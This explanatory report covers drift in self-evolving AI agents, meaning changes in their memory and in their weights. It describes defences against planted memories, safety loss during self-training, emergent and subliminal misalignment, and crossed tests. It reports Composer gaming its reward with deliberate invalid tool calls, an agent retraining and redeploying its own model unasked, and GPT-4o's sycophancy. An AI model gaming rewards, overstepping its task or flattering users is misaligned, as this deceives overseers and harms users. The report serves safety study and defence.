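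1. The operator compares saved copies of the memory and lists the entries that the agent has added, rewritten or deleted.
2. The retrieval log shows which entries were in the model's input when it paid a refund. An entry that the system didn't retrieve can't have affected that action directly, although it may have contributed to a summary that did.
3. The operator restores the agent to the moment before the payment and removes or neutralises one retrieved entry. Neutralising means rewriting the entry to take out the suspect instruction and keep the harmless facts, which the agent may need for the task.
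4. The agent repeats the task several times with the original entry and several times with the altered one, using the same weights, tools and settings.
5. The operator attributes the difference between the two sets of runs to that entry.

For an action y and an entry k, the effect is

Δₖ = π(y | x, θ, m) − π(y | x, θ, m₋ₖ)

where m₋ₖ is the memory with entry k removed or neutralised. Say the agent pays in 30 of 100 runs with its full memory and in 2 of 100 without the note about the five-star refund. That note then accounts for about 28 points. If removing a note about delivery times leaves the rate at 30, the delivery note probably isn't involved.

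The method fails when two entries have the same effect. If the memory holds two notes that each lead the agent to pay, removing either one alone doesn't change the behaviour, so both look harmless. The operator would have to remove them together. The number of combinations to try grows from 15 with four retrieved entries to over a million with 20.

### DriftGuard

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, automate this search for memories that an attacker has planted. At each action, the agent retrieves four memories. A language model neutralises one of them, and the agent then completes the task with and without the change, starting from the same saved state and using the same random seed. The researchers repeat each pair of runs three times and take a majority vote on four questions:

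- Did the agent's next action change?
- Did a successful attack disappear?
- Did a policy violation disappear?
- Did a failed task succeed?

Rerunning every test while a customer waits would take too long, so Pan and colleagues do the reruns in advance and train a smaller model, with seven billion parameters, to predict their results. Before the agent acts, this model reads the task, the history so far and the retrieved memories. If any of its four predicted probabilities reaches a threshold, a larger model rewrites the suspect memory. This defence, DriftGuard, adds about 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 6.2 seconds for the fastest rival defence, and is roughly 20 times faster than rerunning the agent live.

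The DriftGuard defence kept attack success between 3.3% and 6.2% across all nine combinations of three attack types and three benchmarks. It had the largest effect on one benchmark against dormant instructions that took effect only on certain topics. These attacks succeeded in 77.4% of attempts against an undefended agent and in 3.3% with DriftGuard, while ordinary task success rose from 11.5% to 56.1%.

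DriftGuard is weaker at identifying which memory is responsible. On MPBench, a benchmark with a wide range of attacks, about 4% of the retrieved memories caused drift when the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. At a setting that flags 10% of the harmless memories, DriftGuard found 55% of the harmful ones. At those rates, about four in five flagged memories would be harmless. That is tolerable if flagged memories are carefully rewritten, but the flags would be a poor basis for deleting memories or blaming whoever wrote them.

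The threshold also trades off safety and usefulness. When Pan and colleagues set it close to zero, the system rewrote nearly every memory and task success collapsed on all three benchmarks. When they set it close to one, the system rewrote almost nothing and attacks succeeded about as often as with no defence. They chose thresholds from 0.033 to 0.093 using validation data for each benchmark, so an operator would need similar data from their own agent.

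Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their reruns change one memory at a time and so miss interactions between memories. In one of their examples, three of the four retrieved memories were poisoned with a rule that replaced a transaction code. Neutralising only one of them would probably have changed nothing, but the trained predictor flagged all three and the agent used the correct code. The predictor can therefore sometimes catch memories that a single rerun would miss, though one example doesn't show how often.

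They also warn that rewriting may not be safe in new settings or against unfamiliar attacks. Since the tests used planted memories, it is unclear how well DriftGuard would catch memories formed in ordinary use, such as a refund that earned a five-star rating or a user's fondness for skimming novels.

### Checks before a memory is written

An operator can also try to keep bad entries out of the store in the first place. Lam and colleagues propose a conceptual design for this called SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory). It separates the agent that does the work from the process that decides what to keep. Before a new memory becomes permanent, that process checks it for consistency and controls who may access it. The design also reduces the weight of old memories, using the formula

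w = exp(−(Δτ / η)^κ)

where Δτ is the time since the last successful retrieval, η sets how quickly memories fade and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η = 30 days and κ = 1, a memory has a weight of 0.37 after 30 days without use and 0.05 after 90. The system archives or deletes it when the weight falls below a chosen level.

This would clear out stale facts, but it could also remove a rule that the shop needs only at its annual stocktake. The formula doesn't distinguish good memories from bad ones, so a refund shortcut that the agent retrieves every day never fades. Lam and colleagues recognise that checks add delay and that protecting existing knowledge makes an agent slower to adapt. It is still unclear how large these effects would be in practice.

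Tang and colleagues tested each lesson before storing it. Their system, falsification-gated self-evolution, rewrites the lesson as a claim that states when it applies, how the agent's behaviour should change, what effect to expect and how to check the result. It then adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's performance with and without it on three sets of tasks. Eight tasks test whether the lesson helps where it should, 16 are designed to make it fail, and 16 check that the agent can still do what it could do before.

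By default, the system stores a lesson if it improves the target tasks by at least 3 percentage points, fails on no more than 5% of the tasks designed to break it, and lowers scores on old tasks by no more than 1 point on average. If a useful lesson fails only in some identifiable situations, the system narrows the lesson's condition once and tries again. In one run, it stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had passed the usefulness test, and these failed on nearly 23% of the tasks designed to break them.

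The agent therefore gives up many lessons that would have helped with some tasks, but this was worth it on the benchmarks. Without the tasks designed to break lessons, the share of stored lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on a web-navigation benchmark fell from 39.8% to 37.4%.

The system's main drawback is the computing time it needs. It proposes up to three lessons after each task and tests each on 40 other tasks, with and without the lesson, which takes up to 240 extra runs if it can't reuse earlier results. It also needs tasks with answers that a program can check, so it suits lessons about whether a refund followed the rules better than lessons about how to calm an angry customer. When Tang and colleagues replaced the gate with a language model's judgement, web-navigation success fell to 36.7%.

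Even testing a lesson on 16 tasks gives limited assurance. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a lesson must pass every task to meet the 5% limit. But a lesson with a true failure rate of 17% would pass all 16 about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the system would need about 59 tasks without a failure.

### The assumption about the weights

These methods all assume that the model reading the memory has not changed. DriftGuard loads the same checkpoint for both runs in each pair, and its predictor learns from how that model responds. Tang and colleagues test a lesson on the current agent and then store it for later use. SSGM checks a memory store for consistency, which also does not show how a retrained model would act on what it reads.

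Holding the weights fixed is good experimental practice because any difference between the two runs then comes from the memory. Both terms in the equation for Δₖ contain the same θ. If a developer retrains the model in May, an operator who repeats the test in June measures how a note affects the June model, but not how that model differs from January's. Separating the effects of memory and weights requires a crossed test, which runs the old and new weights each with the old and new memory.

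For an agent with frozen weights, the assumption holds as long as the provider doesn't replace the model without notice. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences for static agents rely on the weights and tools staying fixed, which they don't in a self-evolving agent. A lesson that has passed every test may therefore need testing again after each update to the weights. At Cursor's target of one checkpoint every five hours, retesting 104 stored lessons on 40 tasks each would take about 4,200 runs per checkpoint, or roughly 20,000 a day, not counting the comparison runs without each lesson.

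## Evidence that weight updates change behaviour

Developers usually retrain a model to improve one thing, such as its coding. In controlled experiments, such retraining has also made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and some narrow training has changed their behaviour on subjects that never appeared in the training data. Companies have described side effects in deployed models too, but in much less detail.

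### Why training for one purpose changes other behaviour

If the shop retrains its refund agent on conversations about deliveries, the training can also change whether the agent refuses unapproved refunds, because the same weights produce those refusals and its answers about late parcels.

Let g be the gradient of the training loss, a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the error on delivery questions would rise if that weight rose slightly. One simple training step changes the weights by −ηg, where η is a small step size. Let h be the matching list for p, the probability that the agent refuses an unapproved refund. The step then changes that probability by approximately

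Δp ≈ −η (g · h)

where g · h multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, refusals become rarer. Ordinary training does nothing to keep it near zero, so small losses can add up over many steps.

New training can also overwrite earlier learning. The delivery conversations contain no requests for unapproved refunds, so if the agent starts refusing such requests less often, nothing in the training corrects it. This is catastrophic forgetting of a restraint rather than a skill, and testing the agent's answers about deliveries won't reveal it.

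In reinforcement learning, the reward may favour behaviour nobody intended. If giving refunds earns an agent high ratings, it can learn to give them, whether that learning is stored in its weights or its memory.

### Models that train themselves

Besides their memory experiments, Shao and colleagues tested models before and after self-training. Four of the models were trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model writes coding problems, solves them and learns from whether the solutions run correctly, without any other data. These four started from versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

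The researchers gave each model three general sets of harmful requests: HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,300). The coding models also received 160 requests for malicious software from RedCode-Gen. The first three columns give the share of safe answers and the last gives the share of refusals, each before and after self-training.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
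|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| 14B Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| 7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. Some of the smaller drops could be noise on their own, but SALAD-Bench has so many requests that its margin of error is under one point, and its scores fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points. The 7B Coder model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests for malicious software to refusing one. Irrelevant or broken code also counts as a failure to refuse, so the other 159 responses were not necessarily working programs.

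Meanwhile, the training raised the 7B Coder model's score on a set of maths problems from 54.0% to 72.6%, as its designers wanted. A team that tracked only ability would have seen a clear success.

All four models began as base models, which haven't had the safety training assistants normally get before release, so their losses may not show how much a finished assistant would lose. However, Shao and colleagues also tested an agent trained from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had received this training, and it also became less safe.

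To track the decline, the researchers ran Absolute-Zero on the two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them on the HarmBench requests every 10 steps. Safety fell gradually, without the sudden collapse seen in the customer-service memory experiment. A run that lost as much safety as the finished 7B Coder model would lose 28 safe answers out of 400 over 20 intervals. That is an average of between one and two per interval, too few to notice when comparing neighbouring checkpoints.

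Shao and colleagues examined the training problems and found ordinary coding tasks with nothing explicitly unsafe. They then trained a fresh 7B Coder model to imitate the correct solutions, without the reinforcement learning. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-training. They suggest that the pressure to improve at the task, rather than bad data, may be the main cause. The comparison shows that the training method matters a great deal, but it can't isolate pressure as the cause because both methods put pressure on the weights.

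Further safety training partly restored the 7B Base model's HarmBench score, which had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%. Training on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers raised it to 62.75%.

### A computer-use agent that lost its caution

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, a self-trained agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing. During training, a second component sets it gradually harder exercises based on what it can already do. They compared SEAgent with the model it started from on 140 risky tasks. In one, a user asked the agent to insert a frightening picture into an ordinary video to scare people on social media. The original model refused, but SEAgent opened an image editor and began the work.

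The rate at which the agent completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On tasks with phishing websites, it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, but on tasks with CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to block automated visitors), it fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Each category had only about 14 tasks, and the percentages imply that the number of scored tasks changed between the two versions, so the overall increase is more reliable than the change in any single category.

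Part of the increase may reflect greater skill. On ordinary tasks in a code editor, SEAgent's success rate rose from 13.0% to 40.5%, and an agent that finishes more tasks will also finish more harmful ones. Shao and colleagues therefore had a model judge whether the agent intended to carry out the unsafe action, regardless of whether it succeeded. The rate of intended unsafe actions also rose in most categories, which, together with the loss of refusals, suggests that the agent became less cautious.

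### Which training examples do the damage

Harmless examples differ in how much safety they cost. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, took a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers and calculated, for each example i, how strongly it would pull on the weights of the original model:

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ₀)‖

This is the length of the gradient g for one example. They then trained copies of two models on 3,000 examples each, using the examples with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median, or a random set. They measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request.

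| | Before training | Largest gradients | Random | Near the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

The most damaging training examples were ordinary. Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 examples and found that those with the largest gradients were often classification exercises or questions with a short factual answer. The answers in these examples averaged 11.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 54.6 in examples near the median. The original models tend to write long answers, so training them to give a one-word answer requires a large correction. A person screening this data for harmful content would have no reason to remove any of it.

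Bach and colleagues think such corrections push the model back towards its state before safety training. Models trained on the large-gradient examples did end up statistically closer to the untuned version, but the measured link between an example's gradient size and movement in that direction was modest. Short answers and large gradients also occurred together, so it isn't clear which one matters.

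Choosing examples near the median also reduced unsafe answers when models learned four subjects in sequence: general instructions, arithmetic, medicine and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 36.7% of harmful requests after standard training, 31.1% with random selection and 10.2% with selection near the median. Limiting the size of each step, a simpler remedy, reduced the rate only to 31.2%. Models learned the subjects about as well from the selected examples, but choosing those examples increased the computation required by 51%. Results varied widely between stages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average unsafe rate was 18.3%, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points.

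The study draws on earlier work that found models stay safe under small random changes to their weights, then fail abruptly once a change is large enough. Shao and colleagues instead saw a gradual decline. Both findings may be correct, because training isn't a random change and the models differ. An operator therefore can't count on a gradual decline to give warning.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

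Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject produces harmful behaviour on unrelated ones, is a broader change than the loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for the eradication of humanity.

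*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the training data presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. The purpose implied by the data therefore mattered, and someone who inspected only the code would have judged the two datasets equally bad.

Training on other narrow subjects has similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

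Domingues and colleagues warn that many reported misalignment rates are hard to compare. Most studies use between a handful and about fifty questions, and the result can change with the judge or the scoring threshold. A damaged model that answers badly may look misaligned. Their benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. It excludes any item on the same subject as the training data and measures coherence and ability separately.

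The benchmark covered eight open models and 13 training sets. Twelve of these sets had controls trained on the same questions with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. So the bad answers caused the change, not training on the subject alone. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, so an operator who tests only refusals could miss much of the change. The benchmark used one training run per combination, so the variation between runs is unknown.

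Researchers still disagree about why training on narrow data changes behaviour more broadly. The persona study found that four unrelated kinds of bad data acted through a small shared set of directions in the model's internal activity, and that these directions existed before training. Blocking them during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model without this training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. One plausible reading is that training can make bad medical advice more likely by strengthening a general tendency towards bad advice. Spreading the same quantity of bad data across more subjects made the broad effect worse.

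The effect is partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on test questions before the narrow training. From this, they could predict how well aligned the answers to individual questions would be afterwards. The method requires access to the model as well as the data.

### Traits that a reader cannot find in the data

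In most of these experiments, a careful reader could at least see that the training answers were bad. Subliminal learning removes even that clue. Cloud and colleagues discovered it, and *Nature* published their work in April 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Its output never mentions cats.
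3. The researchers train a second model, the student, on those numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers "cat".

The same happens with ordinary prose. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a teacher to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on other subjects, keeping their meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The student acquired the preference even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that a preference learned from numbers also changed the pictures an image generator produced when the generator used the student to interpret text.

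The strength of the effect is hard to predict. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in all eight new tasks tested. But when the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales transferred in nearly 100% of cases, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The LoRA paper attributes it to training with adapters. A reply from July, cited in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), counters that it occurs with adapters of every size, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Even if the effect did depend on adapters, it would matter for continual training, because adapters are a common way to retrain a model with little compute.

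Harmless-looking or narrow data can therefore change a model in ways that someone reading the data would not predict. It is much less certain how often this happens in ordinary retraining. Most of the subliminal experiments used a teacher with a deliberately strong trait, usually a favourite animal, though Gisler and colleagues note that earlier experiments had also transmitted misaligned behaviour. They are most concerned about systems in which models generate their own training data, as many continually trained agents do.

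### An agent that retrained its own model

In all of these studies, people decided to change the weights. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, shows that an agent may do so without being told to. Irregular set up a system in which one open model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The company told the agent that users were receiving wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training.

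The agent traced the errors to the shared model, retrained it and deployed the new version, which then ran the application and any future copies of the agent. In further tests, Irregular showed that such an update could make the model reproduce sensitive information without access to the original source, and could remove a refusal it had learned.

Agents proposed retraining more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models suggested it even when nothing in the task hinted at it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular had given the agent everything it needed, including the ability to deploy a model, so the experiment shows what can happen in such a system but not how common it is. Operators could be wrong to assume that the weights are fixed because no person has changed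 them.

### What companies have reported

Controlled studies can put the same questions to saved versions of a model from before and after training. Outsiders can't do this for the live products described in company accounts, because they can't rerun the old and new versions. Company accounts are still good evidence that side effects occur in deployment, since a company has little reason to invent its own failures. They are weaker evidence about causes, and they include only the failures that someone noticed and chose to publish.

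#### Cursor's Composer

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of frequent retraining. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions with Composer, its coding model, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new checkpoint if nothing has become significantly worse.

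Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. The account gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so the two smaller gains are hard to judge.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward during the same training. The first involved its calls to tools, such as one that reads a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so an invalid call scores better on average than a real attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as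 failures.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often sensible, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. They say the editing rate would otherwise have dropped steeply.

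They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and each exploit serves as a bug report. This holds when users notice a failure and the reward records it. Live use offers less protection against a slow loss of caution, which users may even like.

#### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This was one of the company's periodic updates, not continual training in the sense used here, though its new reward signals included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

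The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured agreeableness, and OpenAI decided to release the update because of the users' response.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished on the 25th. By Sunday the 27th, the problem was clear from early use, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday the 28th it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In the meantime, users were talking to the new weights under revised instructions, so a test run that Monday would have measured the combined effect of both changes.

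OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the problem. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited agreeableness, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen users' stored memory worsen the effect in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. In this account, OpenAI reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed.

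## Why testing memory alone can miss a change in the weights

If an agent updates both its memory and its weights, a change in its behaviour could come from either, as with GPT-4o while both its weights and its instructions were new. The memory is easier to examine, because people can read it, delete parts of it and run the agent again. A memory-only test does just this and does not compare the current weights with earlier ones. The argument that such a test can mislead is short:

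1. An agent's behaviour depends on both its weights and its memory.
2. Both can change after release.
3. A memory-only test examines or varies only the memory.
4. It therefore can't show, in general, how much the weights contributed to a change in behaviour.

### How well the premises hold

An experiment on model upgrades shows how behaviour depends on both memory and weights. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the same 48 invented histories. Each model stored the histories either as free-form notes or as records in a fixed format, where it only filled in the values. Each model then answered 160 questions per history from its own store and from the other model's. The correct answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from its training.

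| | Llama answers | Qwen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Records written by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Records written by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |

With fixed-format records, the choice of writer made almost no difference, but accuracy was 14 points higher when Qwen read them than when Llama did. The writer mattered more with free-form notes, and both models scored 10 to 13 points higher with Qwen's notes than with Llama's. Someone who varied only the store of fixed-format records would conclude that nothing important had changed and miss the 14-point difference between readers. The two models come from different companies and probably differ far more than neighbouring checkpoints do, and the scores measure recall, not safety. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that only the memory or only the weights matter.

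Whether both memory and weights change depends on the agent. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes agents that alter their workflows, skills, memory and parameters at the same time, and notes that each kind of change can erode abilities in its own way. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 research methods for agents that learn, including its own. Five update both the weights and a lasting memory, six only the memory, and two only the weights. For an agent built on a model with frozen weights, the argument matters mainly when the provider replaces the model.

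The third premise is true by definition. The conclusion includes the words "in general" because a memory test can sometimes reveal a change in the weights, and a worked example shows when.

### A crossed test

A crossed test runs all four combinations of old and new weights and memory on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Suppose the shop tests its refund agent this way in June and measures unsafe compliance, here meaning the share of unapproved refund requests that the agent pays. The numbers in this example are invented.

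| | January memory | June memory |
|---|---|---|
| January weights | 2% | 4% |
| June weights | 5% | 15% |

The agent paid 2% of these requests in January and pays 15% in June, a rise of 13 points. Changing only the memory adds 2 points, and changing only the weights adds 3. If these effects simply added up, the June agent would pay 7%. The other 8 points appear only when the new weights and the new memory are combined, which statisticians call an interaction. Write r(θ, m) for the rate with weights θ and memory m, with 0 for January and 1 for June. Then

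interaction = r(θ₁, m₁) − r(θ₁, m₀) − r(θ₀, m₁) + r(θ₀, m₀) = 15 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 8

For example, suppose that by June the memory holds many notes about customers who were pleased to get their money back. The January model mostly follows the manager's rule even with these notes in its input. But retraining has made the June model slightly more likely to give customers what they ask for, and the notes contain examples of doing that.

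The size of an interaction depends on the scale. The new memory doubles the January model's rate, and the new weights multiply the rate by 2.5 when the memory is old. If these effects multiplied, the rate with both changes would be 10%. The 15% rate is still higher than that, so there is an interaction on this scale too, but it is smaller than on an additive scale.

The shop would need about 285 runs of each of the four combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point interaction, based on an extension of the earlier sample-size formula. It would need about 585 runs of each to detect the rise from 2% to 5%, and more than 1,100 to detect the rise from 2% to 4%. Testing each combination with both old and new instructions would double the number of combinations to eight.

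A crossed test shows whether a behaviour now comes from the memory or the weights, but not where its cause originated. If the June model wrote the notes about happy customers, the test counts their effect as coming from the memory, even though the January model might never have written them. In a preliminary check by Goyal and Ray, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence the questions needed, while Llama's kept 64.5%. To find out whether the weights shaped the notes, the shop would have to have both models write notes about the same sessions and compare the results.

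### What the weaker tests show

| Test | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the June memory | Perhaps some suspicious notes, but no rate | Any change in the weights |
| Replay the June memory on the January model | 4%, against 2% with the January memory | The effect of the new weights, alone or with the new memory |
| Swap the memory on the June model | 15% with the June memory, 5% with January's | The rise from 2% to 5% |
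| Restore the January memory and compare with a recorded January rate | 5%, against 2% | How the June memory affects the January model |

Someone who reads the agent's memory may find an instruction to pay. But they can't calculate from the notes how often the agent will pay, and can only guess how a particular model will act on them.

Replaying the June memory on the January model gives 4%, which reveals only 2 of the 13 points. The shop might conclude that the notes were nearly harmless, but the test shows this only for the January model, which customers no longer use.

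The memory swap on the June model is more likely to mislead, because it seems to solve the problem. Restoring the January memory removes 10 of the 13 points, so the shop would probably blame the notes and clear them. But 8 of those 10 points also require the new weights. The shop would also take 5% to be the agent's normal rate, because the test doesn't show that it used to be 2%.

The remaining 3 points are residual drift, the change left after someone restores one part of the agent. The shop can use them to detect the change in the weights only if it recorded the 2% in January on the same tasks, or still has the January checkpoint and can run it.

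A change in the weights can contribute to drift even when restoring the old memory leaves no residual drift. Suppose the June agent paid 15% and the other three combinations all paid 2%. Restoring the January memory would bring the rate back to 2%, and the shop would conclude that the notes were the whole cause. But restoring the January weights would also bring it back to 2%, so the increase depends on both changes. If the shop only cleared the notes, the problem would return with the next batch of similar notes.

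The original example has no single right answer for how much of the 13-point rise is due to the weights. Restoring the old memory removes 10 points and restoring the old weights removes 11. These add up to 21 instead of 13 because both include the 8-point interaction. One convention splits the interaction equally, which attributes 6 points to the memory and 7 to the weights. The four rates are more useful than these shares for deciding what to repair.

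### Interactions in real experiments

Two experiments come close to a crossed test, but both measured task success, not safety. In both, the combined gain from memory and weight updates was smaller than the sum of their separate gains. In the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, weight updates alone added 8.2 points to the success rate, memory alone added 20.6, and the two together added 22.8, an interaction of −6 points.

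Yang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on stored experience from ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Success was 57.0% with neither memory nor training, 82.1% with memory alone, 85.1% with the trained weights alone and 90.3% with their full system. The full system's gain was about 20 points smaller than the two separate gains added together, an interaction of about −20 points. This figure is rough because the 57.0% comes from a separate baseline agent and the full system switches its memory off for some skills. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, since adding both gains to the baseline would give a success rate of 110%. The rest probably arises because the model was trained on much the same experience that the memory held.

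Unsafe behaviour might combine differently, because it usually starts near zero and has plenty of room to rise. We can't tell from these results whether an interaction like the shop's is common.

### When a lesson moves from the memory into the weights

Suppose the shop's agent saves a note in February about a generous refund that earned five stars. In March the developer trains the weights on stored experience, including that note, and the agent develops a habit of giving generous refunds. Someone deletes the note in April, so by June the memory contains no more about generous refunds than it did in January. A memory-only test, which gives the June memory to the January model, finds no change, although the June agent still has the habit.

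With a crossed test, the operator would attribute this change to the weights, where the habit now is. They would still need the training records to learn that it began as a note.

The ENGRAM system deliberately moves lessons from memory into the weights. It trains an adapter on the agent's experience and then tests each skill. If the trained model does about as well without retrieved memory as the original model does with it, and also gets enough of the test items right, the system stops retrieving most of that skill's records. On a set of multi-step reasoning questions, the system stopped retrieving 331 of 600 records. The score (F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer) fell only from 71.1 to 70.9, which could easily be noise. Removing the same number of records at random lowered the score by 3.5 points.

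An operator who tested the agent with and without those 331 records would conclude that they had almost no influence. Some of the records may never have mattered, but the agent had also trained on experience like this, and deleting a record after training doesn't undo its effect on the weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their check covers task performance and doesn't establish anything about safety or privacy.

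Deleted information can also come back if someone clears only the memory or only the weights, which *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) calls "cross-pathway backflow". For example, if the shop deletes its note but the weights keep the habit, the agent may pay another generous refund and save a new note about it. The paper's evidence for backflow is a diagnostic case study, so we don't know how often it happens. The paper also found that deleting from memory takes care even when the weights haven't changed. After the memory's search index was rebuilt, an attacker's score at telling which records had been there fell from 0.547 to 0.518, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

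Research on deletion tends to treat memory and weights separately. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, counts 112 works on recovery out of 435, but almost all of them remove the influence of data from a model's parameters. Chen and colleagues point out that blocking a bad action doesn't show that its cause has gone. The shop would therefore need to test the agent again after it resumes learning, to see whether the refund habit returns.

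### When new weights read old notes differently

The memory can also stay the same while its effect changes. Suppose it holds the note "Ms Ortiz likes things settled quickly". With this note in its input, the January model writes her shorter replies, but the June model pays her refund without checking for approval.

The old and new memory stores are identical, so the usual crossed test can show that the weights matter but can't reveal the role of the note. The operator can find that role by testing each model with and without the note. Suppose the January model pays 2% of unapproved requests in both cases, while the June model pays 3% without the note and 12% with it. The note then adds 9 percentage points for the June model and nothing for the January model.

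A removal test on the June agent alone would also show the 9 points, and the shop would delete the note. Deleting it would help with Ms Ortiz, but the June model would respond the same way to the next similar note.

Some evidence suggests that a model's response to a history depends on which model produced that history. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), researchers replaced the model partway through a series of sessions but kept the earlier history, and the new model shifted towards the behaviour of the one it had replaced. When the large Qwen3.5-27B took over from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it mentioned budgets and verified its work almost as rarely as the small model. When the small model took over from the large one on a web-shopping task, its score rose by about 35 points, compared with a gap of about 50 points between the two models. Copied habits may not explain all of that gain,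 because the large model may also have left the task in a better state.

Old memory could hide a change in the weights for a while. If an operator tests a retrained agent with its full history, the agent may act much like its predecessor, and the difference may appear only as new records replace the old ones. Also running the new weights with an empty memory would help catch the change.

For plain facts, differences in how readers interpret the same notes seem to be a minor problem. Goyal and Ray traced about 80% of the accuracy lost with free-form notes to the writer leaving out or damaging information. In a partial test, rewriting the notes in the new reader's style recovered none of the lost accuracy. But a remark about how to treat a customer leaves much more room for interpretation than a random code does.

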